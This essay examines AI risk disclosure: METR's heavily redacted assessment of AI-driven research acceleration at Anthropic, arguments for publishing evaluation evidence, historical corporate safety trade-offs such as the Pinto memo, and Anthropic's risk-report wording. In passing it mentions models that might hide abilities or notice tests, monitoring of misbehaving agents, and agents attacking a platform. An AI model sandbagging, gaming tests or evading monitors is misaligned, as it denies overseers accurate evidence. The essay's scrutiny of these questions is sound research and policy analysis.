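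Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR nearly meets the financial condition. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. However, METR's *Featured Research* page says that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. Developers measure use of their models in tokens, so free tokens amount to free use of the models.

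METR does depend on Anthropic operationally, since it is there by invitation and its researchers can study the company's internal data only while the company shares it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, but a bank can't ask its inspectors to leave.

### A finding with most of its evidence removed

Three weeks after announcing the tiers, Anthropic let METR publish its most important findings under much looser terms, which allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI development inside the company. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a post printed by ETV Bharat that the project began well before the embedded-evaluator programme and is separate from it. Someone who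 read only the October announcement could easily assume that the narrower rules applied.

| Work | What the company could keep out | What METR could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Any non-public information about itself, or all of it by leaving early | Whether the cuts were important to the conclusions |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made cuts, and whether findings depended on them |
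| Anthropic's top tier, from October 2026 | Only certain kinds of information | What kind of information went, and whether METR agreed |

METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power and staff. They used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse the data.

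METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable calculations give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

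With so many ranges, people will attach one to the wrong claim. Faisal (2026) wrote in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that METR saw a risk of the pace accelerating further "by a factor of 1.3 to 3". METR did warn of further acceleration, but Bot Mutiny gives 1.3 to 3 as METR's uncertainty about the present rate. The estimate and its range would be harder to separate if they were in the same sentence ("about twice as fast, and possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times").

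METR opens the report by stating that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". Opponents of Anthropic may shorten this to "Anthropic redacted most of METR's report". That is a different claim, because METR was describing its most informative evidence rather than the whole report.

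Faisal says the omitted material includes indicators of progress in algorithms, detailed analysis of what might hold development back, and forecasts of future models' results. METR also provides a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and notes that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

Such a table lets readers judge the conclusions one at a time. They can examine the benchmark estimate because METR published the figures and the interval, but they have much less information for judging METR's statement that it saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, largely accepts METR's conclusions but regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Without that analysis, readers who expect progress to slow down have no reasoning to dispute.

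Redaction can also leave the weaker evidence in public view. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. METR has good reason to be wary of such figures, since the programmers in its own 2025 trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Journalists can easily quote the productivity estimate, but not the redacted algorithm data that METR found more informative.

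METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Scripps News reports disagreement within METR's own team, and outsiders can't tell which of its researchers they would have agreed with. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. In a German translation of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

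### Anthropic's defence and Parliament's request

McCandlish defended the redactions as a trade-off, partly on safety grounds. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons, and promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

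He disclosed the trade-off better than most do, naming the harm, the benefit and the people who decided. But he also gave commercial sensitivity as a reason, without saying which redactions it accounts for. A reader who accepts the safety argument but doesn't think a company should hide evidence of danger to protect its profits can't tell how much of the missing material to object to.

A British parliamentary committee has asked for roughly that information. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish operations. Faisal reports that Byrne asked for the unredacted report and the basis for each redaction by 4 December. The committee would accept access to the missing material in another form.

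If the committee read the material in confidence, it could tell the public whether the redactions seemed reasonable, but scientists still couldn't check METR's reasoning. Explanations for the redactions might be more useful to them. If Anthropic marked each redaction either "would help others train models faster" or "commercially sensitive", readers could see how much of the redacted material was withheld on safety grounds.

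### The case for publishing the evidence

Six weeks before METR's assessment appeared, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) made the general case against relying on an evaluator's judgement. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself. People were discussing how outside evaluators could "verify" companies' safety claims or "audit" their promises, which Cotra thought was premature because most of the claims are too vague for anyone to verify.

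Nobody can verify a claim like "our models pose a low risk of escaping human control" the way an accountant can verify that a company has $10 million in the bank, because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the risk. A company may report good scores on tests of its model's behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training improved the behaviour or just taught the model to pass the tests. Cotra concludes that evaluators should spend less effort declaring such claims true or false and more producing evidence about them, as scientists would.

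She wants evaluators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Readers will have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they shouldn't also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

She argues that competitors would benefit because they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, which seldom give enough detail to copy it. If one company publishes exactly how it monitors its agents, another can build the same system and test whether it works. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company staff from developing AI faster, could join the discussion. Readers could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator writes only "we looked carefully and the risk is low," readers can't tell whether the evaluation was thorough or lenient, and companies would have a strong incentive to hire lenient evaluators.

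When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the findings about as well as she can. By METR's own account, its report on Anthropic didn't meet that standard.

Under the approach to risk assessment that METR published on 14 October 2026, it keeps the right to tell readers whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers would then know when they are relying on METR's judgement, though they still couldn't see the evidence.

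An evaluator who insists on such terms may lose the work to one who doesn't. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has therefore written AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. If the most respected evaluators all refused to work below the minimum, a developer would have to accept it or hire somebody less respected, and journalists could ask why. The standard is voluntary, so a developer willing to face that question can still hire a less respected evaluator on weaker terms.

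### Secrets, misuse and dependence

Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence by copying each other's safety measures, while McCandlish fears that they will copy the methods that make development faster. Both can be right, because they are talking about different evidence. A company helps its rivals become safer when it publishes how it catches misbehaving agents, and helps them become faster when it publishes which algorithms doubled its rate of progress.

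METR's assessment was about speed, so it is close to the hardest case for Cotra's principle. Anthropic would have a much weaker argument for redacting a failed test of its monitoring. Even within the assessment, the argument is stronger for some of the missing material than for the rest. A rival could learn a lot from a description of a new training method. If it read a forecast that next spring's model will score 15% higher on some benchmark, it would learn little about how to achieve that gain. Such a forecast might still encourage rivals to hurry, or matter to investors, but Anthropic would have to give those as separate reasons.

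The risk of misuse justifies some secrecy too, though usually only about details. An evaluator can withhold its method and still report that it broke through a model's safeguards in six hours. It can publish more once the developer has fixed the weakness, so some redactions could expire, though trade secrets may stay valuable for longer.

Companies can also avoid redaction by never putting the evidence in a report. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic showed METR the unredacted version, and METR commented on the redactions in its review. Anthropic's February risk report had no specific redactions to comment on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report relied heavily on private evidence that Anthropic only summarised, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models.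 METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

An evaluator can truthfully write "This report contains no redactions" in a report that shows readers almost none of its evidence. The evaluator should also disclose what was left out, next to the conclusions it affects. For example, "We found no bottlenecks, but this finding rests mainly on company data that we can't publish, and our own team disagreed about how to read it" would be hard to quote as proof that there are no bottlenecks.

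It is harder to protect an evaluator that depends on the company for access. METR has shown that it will publish unwelcome findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR wrote that it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds. But METR is well known, and a company that ended its access would attract attention. A small evaluator in its first year, with one client, can't count on that attention to protect it.

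Byrne's committee wants Parliament to change this by law. In a report published nine days before the letter, the committee noted that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models and that AISI, the government's institute, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee proposed a new regulator that could require independent verification of safety claims and delay or prohibit a release.

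An evaluator with a legal right of access could refuse a developer's unreasonable request to delete text without fear of losing access next time. The law would also have to cover publication. American bank examiners, for example, have a legal right to see a bank's records, but the public cannot read their reports.

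## What happened when safety and health trade-offs were published

Sam McCandlish admitted more than most companies do when he called the cuts to METR's report a trade-off. Carmakers, tobacco companies and health services have long weighed money against lives, and some of their calculations have become public because they published them or were sued. Some of these calculations led to huge jury awards or a public apology, and others guided decisions for decades.

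### Money against a life, and one life against another

The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value sacred if a community treats it as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with money causes offence. He calls a trade-off taboo if it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against a budget, and tragic if it sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another.

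In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital manager. In the tragic version, Robert has one liver for two dying boys. In the taboo version, he can spend $1 million on a transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on other hospital needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors. The researchers also varied what Robert chose and whether he found the decision easy. Participants rated him and his decision on seven-point scales, and the researchers combined the ratings into an outrage score.

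Outrage averaged 5.41 when Robert spent the money on the hospital and 2.45 when he saved Johnny. In the tragic version, it averaged about 3.8 whichever boy he saved. The time he took to decide had opposite effects in the two versions.

| Robert's choice | Outrage if he decided quickly and easily | Outrage if he decided slowly and with difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life or $1 million for the hospital | 3.23 | 4.48 |
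| Johnny's life or another boy's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People respected Robert for agonising over a choice between two lives, but they resented him for agonising over a choice between a life and a sum of money, even when he ended up saving Johnny. Outrage was 1.51 when he saved Johnny at once and about 3.4 when he thought about it for a long time first. A company that defends a decision by saying it deliberated for months may therefore make things worse if readers believe it spent those months comparing deaths with profits.

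Readers also disagree about what is taboo. In another experiment in the same paper, student political activists judged nine deals that American law forbids or restricts, such as selling votes, organs or adoption rights. Most were outraged, but the libertarians (only 12 people) hardly minded. The socialists were more offended than the others even by ordinary purchases.

Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as routine or tragic. Robert could try this by saying that he chose between Johnny and the other patients whom the same million dollars would presumably save through better equipment and better doctors. That description would be fair if he could say roughly who those patients were and how many, but misleading if the money was going to a new lobby.

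### What mock jurors punished

The economist W. Kip Viscusi suspected that juries punish companies for having done the calculation at all. In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), he tested this on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) summarises the results of that study and a sequel.

In the main scenarios, a carmaker could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing an electrical design. The change would have cost $400 per car and $40 million in total, or $4 million per life. The carmaker kept the old design, people died, and courts awarded $800,000 in compensation for each victim. Participants then decided whether to add punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company and deter others.

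| What the company had done | Participants who wanted punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of costs and lives | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000, the courts' figure | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No fewer | $10 million |
| Sequel: an engineer's analysis that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
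| Sequel: analysis, with an explanation of why such analyses are useful | 76% | $1 million |

The regulator's figure was a "value of a statistical life", which economists usually estimate from the extra pay people accept for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each receive an extra $910 a year for a one-in-10,000 risk of death, the group receives $9.1 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation was using this value by 2015. At the time of the experiment, the road safety agency used $3 million.

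So the company that followed the government's method and put the higher value on life received the heaviest punishment. Viscusi suggests that jurors took the $3 million as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to get the company's attention.

The last row is the most useful for anyone writing about a trade-off. In that version, the company said that similar analyses had led it to strengthen its doors and make other improvements, and that it had chosen different design changes that might save more lives for less money. This explanation came closer to weighing lives against other lives than against money. Even so, three-quarters of the participants still wanted to punish the company, and the median award fell only to the level for a company that had done no analysis.

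In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, Robert MacCoun accepted the finding but questioned the explanation. Viscusi had attributed the awards partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. MacCoun pointed out that every participant knew about the accident, so hindsight bias can't easily explain why some versions produced larger awards than others. He suggested that ordinary ideas of blame may conflict with risk analysis.

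The wording of the scenarios supports him. The company without an analysis "did not believe" that the risk would be significant, while the others had estimated how many people would die and gone ahead. Many people think it is worse to cause a death knowingly than through a misjudgement, and they can think so without being confused about probability. The experiment doesn't show whether participants objected to the analysis itself or to the companies going ahead knowing that people would die.

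Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticised the wider research programme that included these experiments. The oil company Exxon largely paid for the programme and cited it in its own litigation. Vidmar said he would judge the experiments on their merits, and found them too short and one-sided to support conclusions about real juries. In a different experiment from the programme, one case summary had 30 sentences favouring the injured party and three favouring the company. He also cited studies in which awards fell when the defence proposed its own figure, so a real trial might weaken the effect that Viscusi blamed for the $10 million awards.

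Vidmar counted about 23 punitive damages awards a year in Florida from 1989 to 1998. Slightly over 7% of them concerned defective products, which is fewer than two a year in a large state. A company would be unwise to treat the $10 million as a forecast. But these criticisms give it little reason to expect a jury to credit it for doing the calculation properly.

### The Pinto memo

Ford is the best-known example of a company punished for a safety trade-off. In 1972 another car hit a Ford Pinto from behind on a California freeway, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver died and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

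Ford had written a memo comparing the cost of preventing fuel fires with the benefit. A change costing $11 per vehicle on 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137.5 million. Against this, Ford counted

180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burns × $67,000 + 2,100 burned vehicles × $700 ≈ $49.5 million

and concluded that the change wasn't worth making. In the popular account, Ford worked out that it was cheaper to let Pinto owners burn than to fix their fuel tanks for $11.

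The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this account in 1991 in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. The memo was about fires after rollovers, but Grimshaw's car was hit from behind. Ford had prepared the memo in response to a regulation the road safety agency was considering. The 12.5 million vehicles were roughly a year's US sales of cars and light trucks by all manufacturers, so the 180 deaths were not a forecast for the Pinto. Viscusi writes that the memo was used in court to portray Ford as callous, while others say the judge kept it out of evidence.

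Writers have continued to repeat the story since Schwartz's article corrected it. Nine years after the article, MacCoun wrote that Ford had rejected an $11 change to each Pinto although it expected the change to prevent almost 200 deaths. The Cato Institute's *Pricing Lives*, a 2018 review of a book in favour of such analysis, also links the calculation to the Pinto's rear-mounted tank. Neither writer had an obvious reason to distort the memo, but its scope is harder to remember than "Ford", "$11" and "burn deaths".

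Schwartz's correction doesn't rescue Ford's arithmetic, however. A break-even calculation shows how much depended on the value of a life. If that value is *v*, the change is worthwhile when

180*v* + $13.5 million > $137.5 million

or when *v* is more than about $690,000. The Department of Transportation's later figure of $9.1 million is worth roughly $1.7 million in the money of the early 1970s, so by that standard Ford should have made the change. Viscusi thinks Ford's worst mistake was to use the kind of sum courts award to bereaved families, which mainly replaces lost income and says little about what people would pay to stay alive. The road safety agency had itself published a figure of about $200,000 in 1972, so Ford could claim an official source. Few people who were angry about the memo would have cared.

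General Motors (GM) made the same mistake in a 1973 memo that valued preventing all fuel fires at $2.20 per new car. Its author added that it was "really impossible to put a value on human life", but the caveat did not help. Lawyers used the memo in a case about a Chevrolet Malibu that burned after a drunk driver hit it, arguing that GM could have moved the fuel tank for $8.59 per car. In 1999 the jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages. Using a value of $7 million per life, Viscusi recalculates the benefit as $77 per car, well above the cost of moving the tank.

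Jury awards of this size make news, but companies often pay much less. The judge in the Malibu case cut the $4.8 billion to about $1.1 billion. An appeals court threw out a $250 million award against Chrysler over a door latch. Citing only the verdicts exaggerates how much money a company loses by having written a memo.

### Older people's lives and smokers' deaths

Ford never meant the public to judge its memo. Two other calculations caused an outcry after their authors had released them.

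In 2002 and 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the benefits of the Bush administration's Clear Skies bill on air pollution. Its main estimate gave every prevented death the same value. An alternative estimate used $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million for those 70 and over. Most people killed by such pollution are old, so the lower value reduced the estimated benefits of cleaner air. Opponents called it the "senior death discount", and organisations for older people protested. In May 2003 the EPA's head, Christine Todd Whitman, announced that the agency would stop using the lower value.

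In 2001 Philip Morris released a study by the consultants Arthur D. Little on smoking and public finances in the Czech Republic. The study found that the state gained about 5.8 billion koruna, or $147 million, from smoking in 1999. Most of this was tobacco tax, but up to a fifth came from smokers who died early and so needed less health care, housing and pension money. Anti-smoking groups published an advertisement showing a corpse with a $1,227 price tag on its toe, the saving per dead smoker. Philip Morris apologised for "terrible judgment" and cancelled similar studies in other countries.

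An economist could criticise the Czech study for ignoring the tax that people would pay on whatever they bought instead of cigarettes, but correcting this wouldn't have made the study acceptable. The company sold the product that killed these people, and it presented their deaths as a benefit to everyone else. It couldn't call this a tragic trade-off, because smokers' early deaths weren't a consequence of saving other lives.

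### Two rules that lasted

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for new medicines. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. If a drug costs £24,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds 0.75 of a QALY, each QALY gained costs an extra £32,000.

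For about two decades, NICE generally considered a medicine good value if it cost less than £20,000 per QALY, and wanted stronger reasons to approve one that cost between £20,000 and £30,000. In December 2025 the British government announced that this range would rise to £25,000–£35,000 from April 2026 as part of a deal with the United States on medicine prices. The cost per QALY of the drug in the example was above the old range but is within the new one.

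The NHS has to find the £24,000 elsewhere in its budget, so this may not be good news for patients overall. In 2015 economists at the University of York estimated that the NHS produces one QALY for about every £13,000 it spends on existing services. On that estimate, which is now old, other patients lose about two and a half QALYs for each one the NHS buys at £32,000. Critics of the increase could make this argument because the threshold is public.

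NICE's decisions are often unpopular, and politicians have sometimes worked around them. In 2011 the government set up a Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for drugs that NICE had not approved. But drug companies and patient groups can comment on a draft decision and appeal against the final one. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE had acted unfairly by refusing to give the drug company Eisai a working copy of the economic model behind a decision on Alzheimer's drugs. After the ruling, a company could change the model's assumptions itself and see whether the result changed.

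Oregon created its rule after the death of a real child in Johnny's position. In 1987 the state stopped paying for most organ transplants for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to spend the money on basic care for more people. That December, seven-year-old Coby Howard died of leukaemia while his family was still raising money for a bone marrow transplant. Oregon responded by setting up a commission to rank treatments in public, and the legislature would then decide how far down the list the state could afford to go.

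The commission's first list, in 1990, ranked treatments by cost divided by benefit. Figures that the physician David Hadorn published the following year show what went wrong:

tooth cap: $38.10 / (0.08 × 4 years) ≈ $119

appendix surgery: $5,744 / (0.97 × 48 years) ≈ $123

The 0.08 and 0.97 are the improvements in a patient's quality of life. Tooth caps ranked slightly above a life-saving operation because the price of one operation would buy about 150 caps, whose small benefits added up to slightly more. The formula was working as designed, but most people don't think that capping 150 teeth makes up for a death.

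The commission withdrew the list. For the next one, it sorted treatments into categories, with those that prevent death near the top, then moved items by hand where the result looked absurd. The federal government rejected this version in 1992 because it might discriminate against disabled people, so Oregon revised it again. The plan began in 1994 and extended Medicaid to more than 100,000 people. Oregon has used the list ever since, but its federal permission to limit coverage this way expires at the end of 2026.

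### Why some trade-offs held

| Case | Who gained | Who bore the harm | Was the rule public beforehand? | Who decided? | Was an appeal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's memo | Carmakers and buyers of cheaper cars | People in burning cars | No | The company | Only by suing after an injury |
| EPA's lower value | Industries that pay for pollution controls, and their customers | Older people | Only in the agency's technical analysis | Officials | Through protest and public comment |
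| Philip Morris's study | The company and the Czech treasury | Smokers | No | The company | No |
| NICE's threshold | Other patients | Patients refused a drug | Yes | An appointed committee, within a range that ministers have now changed | Yes |
| Oregon's list | Newly insured people | Patients whose treatment fell below the line | Yes | A public commission and the legislature | Individual hearings and federal review |

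The EPA published its alternative estimate and abandoned it within months, so publishing the trade-off doesn't explain the difference. The EPA's discount for older people was also smaller than the one NICE's method can produce. Suppose one treatment gives a 40-year-old 40 more healthy years and another gives an 80-year-old eight more. In QALYs, the second is worth 80% less, whereas the EPA's reduction was under 40%. But NICE can say that it counts a healthy year equally for everyone, while the EPA had published a lower dollar value for the lives of one group of voters.

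Who gained and who lost seems to matter more. Anyone in England may need an expensive drug at one time and a hip operation at another, so NICE's rule can both help and hurt the same person. Ford shared some of the savings with its customers, but the people who burned to death had never known about the trade-off, let alone agreed to it. An AI developer that releases a risky model is more like Ford, because it earns the revenue while strangers bear much of the risk.

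The bodies that survived could also correct their methods publicly. When people ridiculed the ranking of tooth caps, Oregon could change its formula and keep ranking treatments. Philip Morris had no procedure to revise, so it could only defend the study or apologise for it.

Five famous cases can't establish any of this firmly. The two rules that lasted both came from public health systems with fixed budgets, where everyone can see that money spent on one patient can't be spent on another. Local politics matters too. In 2010 the US Congress barred a federally funded research institute from using a cost-per-QALY threshold like NICE's.

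### Does punishment teach silence?

Viscusi believes carmakers learned from these verdicts to stop putting such analyses on paper. In 2014 GM recalled cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the power and could stop the airbags from inflating. GM attributed 13 deaths to the fault, and by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims. Viscusi found no mention of any safety study in the 315-page report GM commissioned on the affair.

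He did find a GM memo listing words for employees to avoid, including "deathtrap" and "you're toast" but also "defect", "problem" and "safety". Some of this resembles the advice in GAO's audit standards to avoid loaded adjectives, but an auditor following that advice can still write that a switch is defective, which the memo ruled out for GM engineers.

The missing calculation would probably have favoured a recall. GM estimated in 2007 that one would cost $100 million. Thirteen lives at $9.1 million each come to $118 million, before counting injuries. Viscusi concedes that this uses deaths GM couldn't have counted in 2007, but a rough estimate at the time might have made somebody ask whether a recall was justified.

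He also concedes that nobody knows whether fear of lawsuits caused GM's silence. Companies have other reasons to discourage frank memos, such as managers' not wanting to hear bad news. The silence did not protect GM for long, because the regulator published the list of forbidden words with its settlement.

The reply to Viscusi is that some trade-offs deserve condemnation, and a written record may be the only way to discover them. In one case he describes, an internal Ford document recommended delaying fuel-system safety measures until 1976 to save $20.9 million. A woman burned to death in the back of a Ford Mustang II, and the jury awarded $8 million in punitive damages. The quoted passage gives the effect on profits but no estimate of deaths, so a jury that punishes it is not punishing careful analysis.

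Viscusi proposes a legal "safe harbour". If a company used the government's method and value of life, and a safety measure failed the test, an injured person's lawyers could not introduce the analysis in court. If the measure passed and the company still rejected it, the company would have no protection. This would reward companies for using a public rule instead of inventing their own. But the company could still show the jury an analysis that helped its defence, so only one side could decide whether the jury saw it. Viscusi's stronger version seems fairer in this respect, because companies would file their analyses with the Department of Transportation, which could review and approve them before anyone was hurt.

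Governments could also punish concealment more heavily. GM knew about the switch for at least seven years without reporting it, and the road safety agency could fine it at most $35 million. GM later paid $900 million to settle a criminal case, but a manager deciding in 2007 whether to write an honest memo would have known about the $4.8 billion verdict and the agency's much smaller fines.

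## How AI developers report the risks they accept

Anthropic's risk reports are the kind of document that GM discouraged its engineers from writing. The second, *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August and covered models up to 15 July. METR read a fuller, private version, so outsiders can compare part of the public report with what Anthropic wrote for itself.

### What Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

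Anthropic presented its case on misalignment risk as eight numbered claims. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer never intended. Claim 1 is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment. A critic who thinks Anthropic's monitoring would miss a misbehaving model can dispute Claim 5 without disputing the other seven. The company also listed ways it could be wrong, for example if models notice tests more often than it believes.

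ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post written for security specialists, summarises the 186 pages. Two of the four risk ratings got worse, though neither rose above "low". Misalignment went from "very low" to "low", which Anthropic attributed to recent cybersecurity incidents. The other change concerned known types of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had discovered that some of its filters against such requests had been off for eleven months, so it went back and revised the verdict it had published in February.

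The press made two different stories out of this. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with the misalignment rating and with an unreleased model that appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public one. The Next Web put the other story in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Both headlines are accurate, but the 133 million figure includes every unfiltered exchange, and most readers will wonder how many related to weapons. If Anthropic knew how many the filters would have stopped, it should have given that number in the same sentence as the total.

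Anthropic got an embarrassing headline from a failure it had disclosed itself, but it also gained some credit with a demanding reader. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because the company was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. He added the condition that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

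### "Below two" and "about two"

Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up its own research was incomplete. Its safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps build better AI) describes the threshold as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

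In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) gave investors much the same message. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

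Speeding up research by 1.97 times is practically the same as doubling its speed. Research that used to take a year would take about six months and three days at 1.97 times the speed, and six months at twice the speed. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to detect that difference.

"Below two" and "about two" are both true of 1.97, but they lead readers to act differently. If the 95% range around the estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.6 (an invented range, since the real one isn't public), the chance that the true factor was already above two would be roughly 46%. Anthropic suspected its estimate was too high, so we might lower the chance to 35%. We might also assume that taking the precautions too early wastes 1 unit of money and effort, and that lacking them when needed does 3 units of harm.

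expected cost of waiting: 0.35 × 3 = 1.05

expected cost of preparing now: 0.65 × 1 = 0.65

Someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" would reasonably assume the chance is close to zero and wait, whereas "about two, and possibly more" would lead them to prepare now.

METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". I think METR is right, and Anthropic could easily have written, "Our best estimate is just under two, and we may already have passed it."

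In Anthropic's defence, the public wording matched its best guess. It also gave METR the document that showed the difference and let METR disclose the comparison, although it had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's review. A company trying to deceive people would hardly have done either. METR also agreed with the most important conclusion, writing in its review of 5 November that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, even though those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold by then. A campaigner who shortened this to "METR says Anthropic understated the danger" would be misquoting the review, because the understatement was about speed.

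People also confuse two meanings of "twice as fast". Benzinga described a comparison between Anthropic's research and the same research without AI, while METR's November assessment compared the company's progress with its own past. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace by October. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of that increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). On those figures, Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast as before even though AI had not doubled its pace. This doesn't excuse the August wording, since the private doubts were about the same factor as the public claim, but an author who writes "twice as fast" should always state what the comparison is with.

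### A threshold met in a prospectus

Sam McCandlish replied to METR on the day it published. In his post, which ETV Bharat printed, he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research and said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He did not mention the complaint about the August wording, but said the company's promised analysis would cover where it stood against its policy.

The company gave a short answer much sooner, in the paperwork for its share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording from one document to the next. The 2026 sequence, with the August documents added, is as follows.

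| Date | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | Research is faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version of the same report | Just below 2, but possibly above it |
| Early November | Amended prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review | The July models had plausibly crossed it already |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
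| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | Anthropic has met it |

Zinner points out that the last two rows can both be true, although they look contradictory and an opponent could easily present them that way: "Anthropic tells customers no and investors yes." The system card covers one model. In the prospectus, Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build next, and said explicitly that it was not relying on its observations of current ones.

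Under that explanation, a company can meet a threshold because of models it hasn't built yet, so a statement that today's model falls below the threshold doesn't tell readers whether the precautions are due. Anthropic had also revised this threshold since its first risk report, and it listed the change near the front of the August one. To follow Anthropic's position over the year, readers need to know which version of the threshold each statement refers to, and whether the statement is about a model or the company. One line in each document would be enough, such as "We judge this threshold by the company's overall pace, including models we expect within six months."

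### What outsiders could check

Anthropic had published its definition of the threshold, so critics could apply it themselves. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. She wrote this before the company announced it, and Zvi quotes her in his commentary on the assessment.

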